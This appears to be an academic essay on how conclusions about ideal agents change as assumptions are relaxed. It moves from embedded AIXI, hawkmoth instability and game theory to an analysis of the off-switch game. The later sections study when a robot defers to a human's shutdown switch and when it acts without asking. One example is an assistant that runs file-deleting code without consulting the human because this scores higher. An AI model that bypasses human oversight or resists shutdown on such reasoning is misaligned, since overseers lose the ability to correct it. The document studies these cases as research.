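The simplest way to relax AIXI's idealized boundary is to have the agent predict its own actions and observations as a single sequence. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent joint AIXI and test it in perhaps the easiest possible environment, which returns whatever bit the agent has just chosen. They prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, the predictor never becomes reliably confident of this rule, which a person would notice almost at once.

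But the proof picks the actions adversarially, and joint AIXI might never choose them. Wyeth and Hutter also show that rescaling the predictor's probabilities so that they add up to one lets it learn any deterministic computable environment. Whether this extends to environments that involve chance is an open problem. The simplest repair therefore fails less completely than people had assumed.

A more thorough repair uses reflective oracles, which researchers at MIRI developed. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program could. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether its own chance of printing 1 is above one half, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any fixed answer would be false. But a reflective oracle may answer at random when the true chance equals the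 threshold. If it answers yes half the time, the program prints 1 half the time, so there is no contradiction.

With such an oracle, a version of AIXI belongs to its own class of hypotheses, so two of these agents can learn to predict each other. Wyeth and Hutter add that a program can approximate a suitable oracle by making guesses that eventually settle on the right answers, although nobody can tell when. No approximation this good is known for AIXI itself. But the agent still has unlimited computation, and they say it is unclear how it would treat improvements to itself.

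Meulemans and colleagues go further and let the agent's hypotheses describe whole universes that include the agent. One program generates both what happens and what the agent does, so a hypothesis can include events that change the agent's behavior. They offer two kinds of oracle. Under the kind they introduce, all agents must share a prior and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead. Reflective oracles avoid both restrictions but may assign the probability of programs that never finish to arbitrary outputs. Neither kind has to be computable.

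Modeling an agent as part of the world it predicts reverses a well-known conclusion. Suppose two copies of an agent each choose whether to cooperate. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. An agent that treats the other's choice as fixed always gains by defecting, so both end up with 1. An agent that predicts itself as part of the world expects its copy to do whatever it does, so it cooperates and gets 3. The reversal also depends on evidential decision theory, which treats an agent's own choice as evidence about what its copy will do. Causal decision theorists reject that rule because the choice doesn't cause the copy to do anything.

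The repair does not solve the problem of dogmatic priors and may make it worse. An ordinary AIXI can believe that departing from its policy would bring disaster. An embedded agent can also treat the departure itself as evidence that it was in a bad universe all along. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy and environment, some set of beliefs makes that policy the agent's best choice.

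In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring removed the boundary between agent and environment altogether. In their most extreme model, the agent is a string of bits in the computation that runs the universe, so the universe can erase it. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

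### A small error in the equation

We have considered whether systems near a limit resemble the limit. A related question, about structural stability, is whether a small error in a model stays small as the model runs.

Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, imagine three forecasters. Laplace's demon knows the exact equations of a system and its exact state, and can compute anything. A senior apprentice knows the equations but can only measure the state roughly. A freshman apprentice has the same rough measurements and an equation that is slightly wrong. All three study fish in a pond, where x is the population as a share of its maximum. The freshman's equation is the logistic map, and the pond follows a rule with a small extra term:

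$$\text{model: } x' = 4x(1-x), \qquad \text{pond: } x' = 3.92\,x(1-x) + 0.32\,x^2(1-x)^2$$

Over a single step from the same starting point, the two never differ by more than 0.005. Starting both at exactly 0.3 gives these populations:

| Step | Model | Pond |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.840 | 0.837 |
| 3 | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| 5 | 0.088 | 0.097 |
| 7 | 0.872 | 0.903 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.345 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.347 |

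By the tenth step the pond has eight times as many fish as the model predicts. Small errors in the starting value grow just as quickly, but the senior apprentice can still give accurate probabilities for each outcome by running the correct equation from many plausible starting points. If the freshman does the same with the wrong equation, the probabilities will be wrong. Bradley, Frigg and colleagues stress in *Model Error and Ensemble Forecasting* that this method, which weather forecasters use, does not help with errors in the model's structure.

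Frigg and colleagues write that if a nonlinear model has even the slightest structural error, its ability to produce predictions fit for decisions "is compromised". They connect this with a lack of structural stability, which their colleague Erica Thompson named the hawkmoth effect, after the butterfly effect. They also hold that anyone who uses a nonlinear model for prediction has to show that it doesn't have this problem.

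Nabergall and colleagues think this confuses chaos with a lack of structural stability. In a chaotic system, almost any small change in the starting point leads to a large error. A model lacks structural stability if even one nearby model behaves in a qualitatively different way, regardless of how large the error is or how many other nearby models share it. Chaos makes prediction as bad as possible, whereas a lack of structural stability means only that prediction isn't guaranteed to be as good as possible. Their example is the solar system, whose models lack structural stability but predict very well.

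In Volterra's predator–prey model, the populations swing indefinitely. The model lacks structural stability because adding any ceiling on prey makes the swings fade. With a high enough ceiling, though, they fade so slowly that leaving it out would hardly affect a forecast for the next decade.

Nabergall and colleagues also reject the claim that mathematics shows the problem to be typical. Stephen Smale proved in 1966 that some unstable models stay unstable under any small enough change. His proof doesn't show that most models are unstable, because there is no agreed way to measure what share of all possible models is unstable. They conclude that people must check each case. In climate science, small changes to a model usually have small effects, but not always. Seven to ten days before Hurricane Sandy struck in 2012, a European weather model predicted that it would hit New York, while an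 American one predicted that it would move out to sea.

*An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths* (Frigg and Smith, 2022) replies that the criticisms fail. It claims that structural error places "in-principle limits" on forecasts of probabilities made with structurally unstable models. This claim is narrower than the earlier one about all nonlinear models, and easier to accept. Frigg and Smith are right that better measurements and more computing power won't remove the limit. But it could apply after ten steps or after ten million years, and Nabergall and colleagues are right that only a calculation or a test for the particular model can show which.

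Whether the pond model misleads also depends on what we use it to predict. The model's population averages 0.5 over a long run, and the pond's averages about 0.4975, so the error that ruins the forecast for step ten changes the long-run average by only half a percent. Other small errors can change the long-run behavior much more. If the coefficient in the logistic map is 3.82 instead of 4, the population wanders chaotically, but at 3.83 it settles into a repeating cycle of three values.

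### Long-run predictions about agents

Some arguments about AI concern an agent's distant future, for instance after it has redesigned itself many times. An ideal-agent model used in such an argument has structural error, because no real system maximizes perfectly. The hawkmoth dispute is a reason to ask whether that error shrinks or grows with each redesign.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on that. Suppose each round adds a departure of 0.005 from the ideal and multiplies the existing departure d by a factor λ:

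$$d' = \lambda d + 0.005$$

If λ is one half, the total never exceeds 0.01, and the ideal agent remains a good guide indefinitely. If λ is 1, the total reaches 0.5 after 100 rounds. If λ is 2, it passes 0.5 in the seventh round. The error in a single round is the same in all three cases, so a one-round test can't distinguish them.

Predictions about patterns may stay accurate for longer than predictions about particular events, as they did in the pond. The prediction that "agents of this kind tend to gather resources" could hold despite errors that would make a forecast of one agent's action at step 1,000 wrong. It would still need checking, since a small change can also replace one pattern with another.

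Predictions about AI can also change how developers build it. Northcott (2022), in *Reflexivity and fragility*, uses "reflexivity" for cases in which studying a target influences it, and "fragility" for relations that hold only intermittently. For example, a developer who expects a model to resist shutdown may train it differently, which changes the relations the prediction relies on during the period it covers.

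Researchers can estimate something like λ directly for existing systems. They could run a system twice on the same long task, make a small change early in one run, and measure whether the two runs then diverge or converge.

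## Small departures from rationality in economics and game theory

In the pond model, a small error grew from one step to the next. In an economy, an error can also grow as it passes from one person to another, and economists have spent about forty years working out when it does. Their standard models assume that people maximize expected utility, as the ideal agent does. Experimenters can put real people in the situations these models describe, so economics is a good place to learn what reverses a conclusion about ideal agents.

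### Errors that cost little and matter a lot

In 1985 George Akerlof and Janet Yellen pointed out that a mistake can be almost free for the person who makes it and still matter to everyone else. They called such behavior near-rational. The reason is that a profit curve is flat at its peak. If p* is the price that maximizes a firm's profit π, and Q is the quantity it sells, then charging δ too much gives

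$$\pi(p^*+\delta) \approx \pi(p^*) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,|\pi''(p^*)|\,\delta^2, \qquad Q(p^*+\delta) \approx Q(p^*) + Q'(p^*)\,\delta$$

Suppose a firm with no production costs sells 100 − p units at price p. Its best price is 50, which earns 2,500. If it raises its price to 50 + δ, it earns 2,500 − δ² and sells 50 − δ units, so its loss is proportional to δ², while the change in its sales is proportional to δ. Its customers also lose some of their surplus, the difference between what they were willing to pay and what they paid.

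| Overcharge δ | Profit lost | Sales lost | Customers' surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04% | 2% | 4% |
| 5 | 1% | 10% | 19% |
| 10 | 4% | 20% | 36% |

In Akerlof and Yellen's model of business cycles, some firms leave wages and prices unchanged when the money supply changes. Each gives up very little profit by doing so, but output and employment in the whole economy change by much more.

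The harm to society is proportional to δ only because the firm's price was already too high. If the price had started at the cost of production, which is zero here, an overcharge of δ would have cost the firm and its customers only δ²/2 in total, even though sales would still have fallen by δ.

Near an optimum, small mistakes reduce an agent's payoff very little. A firm can earn within 0.04% of its maximum profit, for example, while its sales differ by 2% from the ideal firm's. This weakens the common argument that the ideal agent is a good model because people learn to avoid mistakes that hurt them. Whether markets remove irrational traders is a separate question.

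### When other agents copy an error or offset it

Akerlof and Yellen's result is about the direct effect of an error. People also respond to one another's errors, and the economists John Haltiwanger and Michael Waldman showed in the 1980s that the outcome depends crucially on the direction of that response. Actions are strategic complements if each agent wants to do more when others do more, as when a shop can charge more because its competitors do. They are strategic substitutes if each agent wants to do less when others do more, as when drivers avoid a crowded road.

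A simple model shows the difference. Suppose a share s of agents are naive and miss the fully rational outcome by d. The rest are rational, and each changes its action by b for every unit by which the average changes. The average then misses the rational outcome by D, where

$$D = s\,d + (1-s)\,b\,D, \qquad\text{so}\qquad D = \frac{s\,d}{1-(1-s)\,b}$$

The next table gives D as a share of the naive agents' error.

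| Naive agents | Complements, b = 0.9 | No response, b = 0 | Strong substitutes, b = −9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| 90% | 99% | 90% | 47% |

With strong complements, rational agents do best by following the crowd, so if a tenth of the population is naive, the average moves more than halfway toward their mistake. With strong substitutes, rational agents remove more than half of everyone else's error even when they make up only a tenth of the population.

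When choices are substitutes, rational agents can even cancel other people's errors completely. Suppose 1,000 drivers choose between two equally good roads, so ideal drivers would split evenly. If 600 drive by habit, 450 on one road and 150 on the other, the remaining 400 can restore the balance if 50 take the first road and 350 take the second. They fail only if more than 500 drivers take the same road by habit.

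Experiments show the same pattern. In 1995 Rosemarie Nagel asked people to choose a number from 0 to 100, with a prize for whoever came closest to two thirds of the average. If everyone is rational and everyone knows it, all the players choose 0. The average choice in the first round was about 37, so the best choice was about 25 rather than 0.

In an experiment published in 2001, Ernst Fehr and Jean-Robert Tyran had groups of four players set prices that were complements, meaning that each player did better by charging more when the others charged more. Halfway through, after fully warning the players, they cut the money supply to a third of its original level, which lowered the average equilibrium price from 18 to 6. When the payoff tables listed amounts of money without adjusting for the price level, groups of people took many rounds to reach the new equilibrium. People whose three opponents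 were computers programmed to respond rationally adjusted much faster, so confusion about the payoffs explained only a small part of the delay. Most of it came from people expecting, largely correctly, that others would keep prices high.

In 2005 Fehr and Tyran argued that this dependence on complements and substitutes is general. They compared how people set prices in the two cases after an announced monetary shock. Prices reached the new equilibrium very quickly with substitutes but adjusted slowly with complements, where the players lost a good deal of money along the way. The same kinds of people making the same kinds of mistakes therefore supported the rational prediction only in the market with substitutes.

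In all these cases, the damage still shrinks as the naive share shrinks. With b = 0.9, a naive share of 1% moves the average by only 9% of the naive error. But when b = 1, rational agents want only to match the average, so any common price is an equilibrium, and a single stubborn agent determines where the whole group ends up.

### The electronic mail game

Ariel Rubinstein described a game with this kind of sensitivity in 1989. Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, and Strzalecki (2014), in *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs*, both analyse a version in which two players must decide separately whether to take a risk. Strzalecki presents the players as generals facing an enemy that is equally likely to be weak or strong. Each general's payoffs are as follows.

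| | The other attacks | The other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Attack a weak enemy | 1 | −2 |
| Attack a strong enemy | −2 | −2 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 |

Even against a weak enemy, a general should attack only if the chance that the other will attack is above two thirds.

One general, North, learns whether the enemy is weak. If it is, North's computer automatically emails South's computer, which automatically confirms, and North's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a probability ε of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does. Each general then sees only how many messages their own computer sent. If ε is 0.1, the computers send ten messages in total on average.

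After a long exchange, both generals know that the enemy is weak, both know that both know it, and so on for many levels. They lack only common knowledge, which would require the levels to continue forever. The following argument proves that generals with common knowledge of each other's rationality never attack, even though it seems obvious that they should.

1. If North's computer has sent nothing, the enemy is strong, so North holds back.
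2. If South's computer has sent nothing, either the enemy is strong (probability 0.5) or it is weak and the first message got lost (0.05). The chance that it is strong is therefore 10/11. Attacking would give South at most −2 × 10/11 + 1 × 1/11, or about −1.73, so South holds back.
3. If North's computer has sent one message, either that message got lost (0.1) or the reply did (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). The chance that it never arrived is 10/19, and in that case South holds back, by step 2. Attacking would give North at most −2 × 10/19 + 1 × 9/19, or about −0.58, so North holds back.
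4. If South's computer has sent one message, the chance that it got lost is again 10/19. North would then have sent only one message and would hold back, by step 3. So South holds back too.

The same reasoning covers two messages, then three, and every number after that. In general, the most a general can expect from attacking after at least one message is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon) - 2}{2-\varepsilon} = -\frac{1+\varepsilon}{2-\varepsilon}$$

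As ε approaches zero, this amount approaches −0.5, so the generals would not attack even if the network lost only one message in a billion. If they had common knowledge that the enemy was weak, both attacking would be an equilibrium. This is a singular limit like those in physics, but here the discontinuity comes from what the agents know about each other.

The result depends on the payoffs. If a joint attack gains M and a lone attack loses L, each step of the argument works only when L is greater than (1 − ε)M. If L falls from 2 to 0.5 while ε stays at 0.1, step 3 fails. North can then expect up to 0.21 from attacking after one message, and there is an equilibrium in which each general attacks whenever their own computer has sent at least one message.

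The same kind of jump occurs beyond this game and its odd email system. A type is a complete description of what a player believes, and Chen and Xiong (2013) prove in *The e-mail game phenomenon* that nearly all the types economists use show such a jump in some simple game. Their result covers types in models with finitely many types and in models where everyone starts from the same prior.

### One chance in a hundred of a different opponent

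Rubinstein compared the email game with the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which a tiny doubt has the opposite effect and makes cooperation possible. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 1 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets a > 1 and the cooperator gets b < 0.

If two rational players both know that their repeated prisoner's dilemma has exactly N rounds, they defect in the last one because nothing comes after it. Their choices in the round before therefore can't affect the last round, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In experiments, people often cooperate for many rounds and earn more than this theory predicts.

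In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) changed one assumption by having one player, Column, assign a small probability δ to the other, Row, being able to play only tit-for-tat. A tit-for-tat player cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move.

Suppose Row is in fact rational and both have cooperated so far. If Row defects, Row gains at most a once, but Column then knows that Row is not a tit-for-tat player, and both defect for the rest of the game. If Row cooperates, Column's doubt survives. Column can therefore still expect to gain from cooperating, and Row can share in that gain by continuing to imitate tit-for-tat. Kreps and colleagues show that with n rounds left, cooperating is worth at least b + δ(n − 2) + 3b − a to Row. That exceeds a whenever

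$$n > \frac{2a - 4b + 2\delta}{\delta}$$

They also prove that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit, which depends on δ and the payoffs but not on the length of the game. In any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on, defection can occur only in a final stretch at most one round longer than that limit. With a = 1.5 and b = −1, that stretch is at most 73 rounds if δ is 10%, 703 if δ is 1% and 7,003 if δ is 0.1%. In a game of 10,000 rounds, a 1% doubt therefore replaces constant defection with cooperation for at least the first 9,297 rounds.

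These limits are loose. Kreps and colleagues note that if Column were certain of facing tit-for-tat, the formula would allow up to ten rounds of defection, although Column should defect only in the last.

Any fixed level of doubt leads to cooperation if the game is long enough, but if the game's length is fixed, shrinking the doubt towards zero restores the original prediction of constant defection. Whether the ideal result is fragile or robust therefore depends on how long the game is.

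The kind of doubt matters as well as its size. Kreps and colleagues also consider a player who might enjoy mutual cooperation, so that a is below 1 for that player. If only one player is suspected of this, both still defect throughout. If each suspects the other, there is an equilibrium with long cooperation, but there are also equilibria without it. A theorist who tried only the one-sided version would wrongly conclude that the defection result holds despite small doubts about the players.

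*Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds also makes cooperation possible, along with almost any other outcome that gives each player at least what that player could secure alone. The more realistic model is much less informative because it replaces a single prediction with a huge range of them.

In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the model of Kreps and colleagues directly with real players in the laboratory and found that it predicted their behavior well. This supports keeping the rational agent in the model and making it less certain about its opponent.

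### How close is close to common knowledge?

Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, proposed a test for telling in advance which gaps in knowledge are harmless. The test uses common p-belief. A fact is common p-belief if everyone gives it a probability of at least p, everyone gives a probability of at least p to everyone's doing so, and so on without end.

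Suppose that when the enemy is weak, a loudspeaker announces it, and each general independently has a 95% chance of hearing. A general who hears is 95% sure that the other heard too, so when both hear, the enemy's weakness is common 0.95-belief, though not common knowledge. If a joint attack is worth 1 and attacking alone is worth −2, a general who hears expects 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.85 from attacking, provided the other also attacks after hearing. Imperfect communication therefore doesn't rule out coordination.

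Emails fail because the doubt takes a different form. Morris (1999), in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, analyzes a pattern of information like the email game's. When p is one half or more, each further level of belief about belief rules out the lowest remaining message count, until none is left. The fact therefore never becomes common p-belief, however many messages get through. This result applies to the generals because each needs to be two-thirds sure.

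Morris also shows that giving people more information can make common belief disappear. Suppose the enemy is strong only 1% of the time and the generals learn nothing. Both can attack, and each has an expected payoff of 0.99 − 0.02 = 0.97. If the email system then connects them, with a 1% chance of losing each message, neither ever attacks and both get zero. Free information can therefore harm two ideal agents who need to act together, although it never harms an ideal agent acting alone, such as the delivery robot with its traffic bulletins.

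Strzalecki points out that this line of research removes the paradox by changing what counts as close. A thousand confirmations seem close to common knowledge, but they are far from it by the new measure. This explains people's intuitions less well than one might want. The measure is still useful for checking a model, because someone can calculate p from the communication system before knowing what the generals will do.

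### Limited reasoners and uncertain ones

Strzalecki keeps the intuitive measure of closeness but limits how deeply each agent can reason. A level-0 general attacks without thinking. A level-1 general responds to a level-0 opponent, and a general at a higher level responds to some mixture of opponents from the levels below.

Consider North at level 2 after sending one email. If that email got lost, a level-0 South still attacks but a level-1 South holds back. If q is the probability North gives to level 1, attacking is worth

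$$1 - 3q\,\frac{1}{2-\varepsilon}, \qquad\text{which is positive if}\qquad q < \frac{2-\varepsilon}{3}$$

With ε = 0.1, North attacks if q is below about 63%. Strzalecki proves that some finite number of messages is enough for everyone to attack if deep reasoners do not keep concentrating their beliefs on the levels just below their own. This holds even if nearly a third of the players have no limit on their reasoning, provided they know how common such players are.

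Limited reasoning alone is not enough for this, because the result depends crucially on what agents believe about the limits of others. If all players instead think their opponent is exactly one level below them, North needs more than k/2 messages at level k, and the number required grows without limit as k increases. There is also an equilibrium in which level-0 generals hold back and everyone else does the same.

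Experiments that Colin Camerer described in 2003 partly support this account. In early rounds of a version of the email game, few players chose the safe action, and none did after six or more messages. With repetition, though, players waited for more and more messages, until the number they wanted exceeded the maximum the experiment allowed. The ideal model was therefore a poor guide to beginners and a better one to experienced players. Strzalecki suggests that players either learned what others were like or began to reason more deeply. (The cap on messages makes the experiment formally different from Rubinstein's game, and players in some similar games behaved differently.)

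Lederman rejects the assumption that players have common belief in one another's rationality. In ordinary decision theory, being rational means choosing well given one's beliefs. It doesn't require certainty about the laws of physics, so it is hard to see why it should require certainty that someone else is rational, let alone certainty at every level of belief about others' beliefs.

He backs this up with a model in which ε is 0.1 and each player has two possible types. One type of the first player is irrational and takes the risky action after a single message, even though doing so has an expected payoff of −11/19. One type of the second player assigns that irrational type a probability of 60%, which makes the risky action rational after one message, with an expected payoff of 7/19. The remaining type of each player can then rationally take the risk after two messages. When those two types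 meet, they coordinate even though both are rational and certain that the other is. They can do so because they aren't certain that they are both certain.

A 60% chance of irrationality is a large doubt, but Lederman shows that the model can be extended so that the doubt appears only at an arbitrarily high level and coordination remains possible. He compares common belief in rationality to treating bodies as points in physics, which gives correct predictions under conditions that physicists understand. The email game falls outside the conditions in which assuming common belief in rationality works. Concluding from it that people need common knowledge to coordinate would mistake a consequence of the idealization for a fact about people.

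Lederman officially leaves open which common-knowledge assumption is at fault, and the laboratory evidence doesn't settle it. Strzalecki's beginners and Lederman's rational doubters can both attack after a few messages. More practice might change a beginner's behavior by deepening their reasoning, while a doubter would need evidence about the opponent.

### What predicts a reversal

The most useful sign is whether an error's influence fades as it passes from agent to agent. In the price model with b = 0.9, a naive agent's error shifts the others by 0.9 times its size at the next step, 0.81 times at the one after, and so on. These effects add up to at most ten times the original error, so a small enough departure does little harm. In the email game, the influence does not fade. Once one general is sure to hold back after a given number of messages, the other is sure to hold back at the next,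 and so on along the whole chain. Fading plays the same role here as the factor λ did when an agent redesigned itself repeatedly.

| Situation | How others respond to a departure | Does its influence fade? | Effect of a small departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers on two roads | They offset it | Yes, at once | None, if enough drivers respond |
| Prices with b = 0.9 | They partly copy it | Yes | Up to ten times the direct effect |
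| Email game with a penalty of 2 | They copy it fully | No | Reversal |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | They cooperate to exploit it | Not until near the end | Reversal if the game is long enough |

A long chain of reasoning is another warning sign, especially if every step requires certainty about what someone else believes. The argument for defecting in the first of 100 rounds depends on 99 layers of belief about rationality, while no such beliefs are needed for the last round. The proof is therefore more trustworthy about the end of the game than about the beginning, and players defect near the end both in experiments and in the model of Kreps and colleagues.

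An agent can also be close to ideal by one measure and much further from it by another. In Akerlof and Yellen's model, the firm's profit stays close to the ideal, while its sales deviate fifty times more in percentage terms. Similarly, showing that an agent scores nearly as well as an ideal one tells us little about side effects that the score leaves out.

By these signs, this kind of reversal is less likely in a model of one maximizer in an environment that doesn't respond to it. It is more likely when a machine's best action depends on its beliefs about a person's judgment, and the person's best action depends on what the machine will do.

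## The off-switch game as its assumptions are relaxed

In the off-switch game, a robot decides whether to let a person turn it off, and its best choice depends on how far it trusts the person's judgment. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the model in response to an old worry that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to keep itself running, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. The paper proved that the robot has a reason to leave the switch alone if it is unsure what the person wants and the person chooses rationally. Other researchers have since relaxed most of the proof's assumptions, so the game is a good place to apply the checklist drawn from the predator–prey models.

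### Why an uncertain robot waits

A robot is considering an action that is worth U to the human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot wants whatever is best for the human, and it has three choices:

- act at once, bypassing the switch, which yields U;
- switch itself off, which yields 0;
- propose the action and wait, after which the human either allows it (U) or presses the switch (0).

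The proof that it should wait for a rational human is short.

1. A rational human allows the action if U is positive and presses the switch if U is negative. Waiting therefore yields U or 0, whichever is larger.
2. Whatever U turns out to be, that is at least as much as acting yields and at least as much as switching off yields.
3. The same must hold on average, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives.
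4. If the robot thinks U might be positive and might be negative, waiting is strictly better. It beats acting in the bad cases and switching off in the good ones.

For example, suppose the robot gives the action a 90% chance of being worth 10 and a 10% chance of being worth −50. Acting is worth 4 on average, switching off 0 and waiting 9. If π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, the incentive to wait is

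$$\Delta = E[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{E[U],\,0\}$$

which is 5 here. The robot waits because the human's decision carries information about U. If the switch went off at random, like a lightning strike, waiting would never beat the better of the other two choices. A confident robot has a smaller incentive to wait for a rational human, but never a negative one. A robot that is certain of U is merely indifferent between waiting and its best alternative.

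### A human who makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler's judgment is poor, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

They model milder errors by assuming that the human allows an action worth U with probability

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}}$$

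where β measures how noisy the human's choices are. At β = 0.25, the human wrongly stops an action worth 0.25 about 27% of the time, but an action worth 1 only about 2% of the time. Suppose also that the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, proved that waiting is then optimal exactly when

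$$\sigma^2 \ge 2\,|\mu|\,\beta$$

A different derivation from theirs starts with the formula for Δ and pairs each possible value u with −u.

1. If μ is positive, the best alternative to waiting is acting. The two differ only when the human presses the switch, so Δ = −E[U(1 − π(U))].
2. Take any positive u. If the action is worth u, the human wrongly stops it with probability 1 − π(u), and waiting loses u. If it is worth −u, the human rightly stops it with probability π(u), and waiting saves u.
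3. Let f be the density of the robot's belief. The pair adds u[π(u)f(−u) − (1 − π(u))f(u)] to Δ, which is positive when

$$\frac{\pi(u)}{1-\pi(u)} > \frac{f(u)}{f(-u)}, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad e^{u/\beta} > e^{2\mu u/\sigma^2}$$

4. The value of u drops out of this comparison. Every pair is positive if σ² > 2μβ, every pair is zero if the two sides are equal, and every pair is negative otherwise.

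If μ is negative, the best alternative is switching off, and the same steps give the threshold with |μ| in place of μ.

In the third step's inequality, the left side is the odds that the human correctly judges an action of this size, and the right side is the odds, under the robot's belief, that the action is good rather than equally bad. The robot waits when the human is a more reliable judge than the robot. With μ = 1 and β = 0.25, that requires σ to be at least 0.71.

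A robot that is certain of a nonzero U never waits for a noisy human, since σ is zero and the other side of the threshold is not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reach the same conclusion. (Their printed formula for this case has its two halves interchanged.)

The exact threshold depends on the bell curve and on the assumption that people rarely make big mistakes. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop both. Suppose the action is good with probability q, with an average gain of G when it is good and an average loss of L when it is bad, and the human decides correctly with probability r in either case. Then waiting beats acting when

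$$\frac{r}{1-r} > \frac{q\,G}{(1-q)\,L}$$

In the earlier example, with a 90% chance of gaining 10 and a 10% chance of losing 50, the human needs to be right more than 64% of the time. If the possible loss is only 5, the threshold rises to about 95%. The exact formula has changed, but the robot still weighs its own reliability against the human's.

### Small stakes and opposite choices

The next table shows the incentive to wait when the robot expects the action to be worth 1.

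| Robot's uncertainty σ | Human's noise β | Incentive to wait Δ | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | +0.059 | Wait |
| 0.5 | Near 0 | +0.0042 | Wait |
| 0.3 | Near 0 | +0.00003 | Wait |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 | Indifferent |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.020 | Act |
| Near 0 | 0.25 | −0.018 | Act |
| Near 0 | 0.1 | −0.00005 | Act |

When the robot is almost certain and the human is almost rational, the robot's choice depends on which imperfection vanishes first. The robot waits if the human's noise goes to zero while the robot keeps some uncertainty, but it acts if its own uncertainty goes to zero while the human keeps some noise. As in other singular limits, the ideal case doesn't determine what happens near it. However, the payoff at stake shrinks smoothly to zero in both limits.

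A small change in the model can therefore reverse an agent's choice while barely lowering its payoff. This can happen when two options nearly tie, because an agent that maximizes expected utility picks the better one however small the difference. A theorem that the robot earns close to the maximum may still hold after a small departure from its assumptions when a theorem that the robot waits does not. People who want to keep control of a machine usually need a theorem about what it will do, like the second one.

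The small stakes suggest a simple repair, which is to give the robot a bonus for waiting. With this kind of human noise, waiting lowers the robot's expected utility by at most about 0.28β, whatever its belief, because u/(1 + e^(u/β)) never exceeds that amount. A bonus slightly larger than that would make the robot always wait. But the repair relies on people rarely making big mistakes. If the human wrongly stops a tenth of all good actions, however valuable, waiting can lower expected utility by a tenth of U, so no fixed bonus is large enough in every case.

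The stakes are also small only by the robot's estimate. Suppose the robot is almost certain that an action is worth 1, but its true value is −50. At β = 0.25, the robot acts without deferring to the human, to avoid an expected loss of 0.018. The human then loses 50, though they would almost certainly have pressed the switch if the robot had deferred.

Designers could instead make the robot less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this and found that the robot waits more readily but becomes less useful to the human, especially when it has more actions to choose from. It is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Milli and colleagues found that when people aren't perfectly rational, a robot that follows literal instructions can also serve them less well than one that acts on their underlying preferences.

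### A robot that updates imperfectly

In the variants so far, only the human makes mistakes. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, also relaxed the assumption that the robot updates perfectly. In 1,000 simulations, a robot learned a human's utility function from 30 noisy choices between pairs of options, then decided whether to act, defer or do nothing. Exact Bayesian calculation takes a lot of computation, so they compared a computationally intensive sampling method with two approximations that need less computation and with a single best guess that carried no measure of uncertainty.

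The sampling method and the two approximations led to similar decisions. The robot with only a best guess, which came from the same 30 choices, never deferred. Rough updating therefore barely changed the conclusion, but leaving out uncertainty reversed it.

Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers should not estimate human utility with a model, such as a neural network, that gives no measure of uncertainty. Their result applies only to single-point predictions, so it doesn't rule out a network that produces well-calibrated probabilities.

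### When the human knows less than the robot

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption and keep the human perfectly rational. In their main example, an AI assistant has code that will delete some files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

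| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human can't tell which code it has. The human's best response is then to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The assistant can do better by running legacy code without asking and waiting only when it has modern code. The human then knows that any request concerns modern code and agrees only on version 2.0. This raises the average payoff to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, the most the pair can achieve. So even an assistant that shares a rational human's goals can have a reason to bypass the switch.

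A small gap in knowledge doesn't have this effect here. Suppose the human also finds out the code type a fraction t of the time, and the assistant can't tell when. Always waiting then earns 1 + t, because a fully informed human gets an average of 2. Running legacy code without asking still earns 7/4, so always waiting is best as long as t is at least 3/4.

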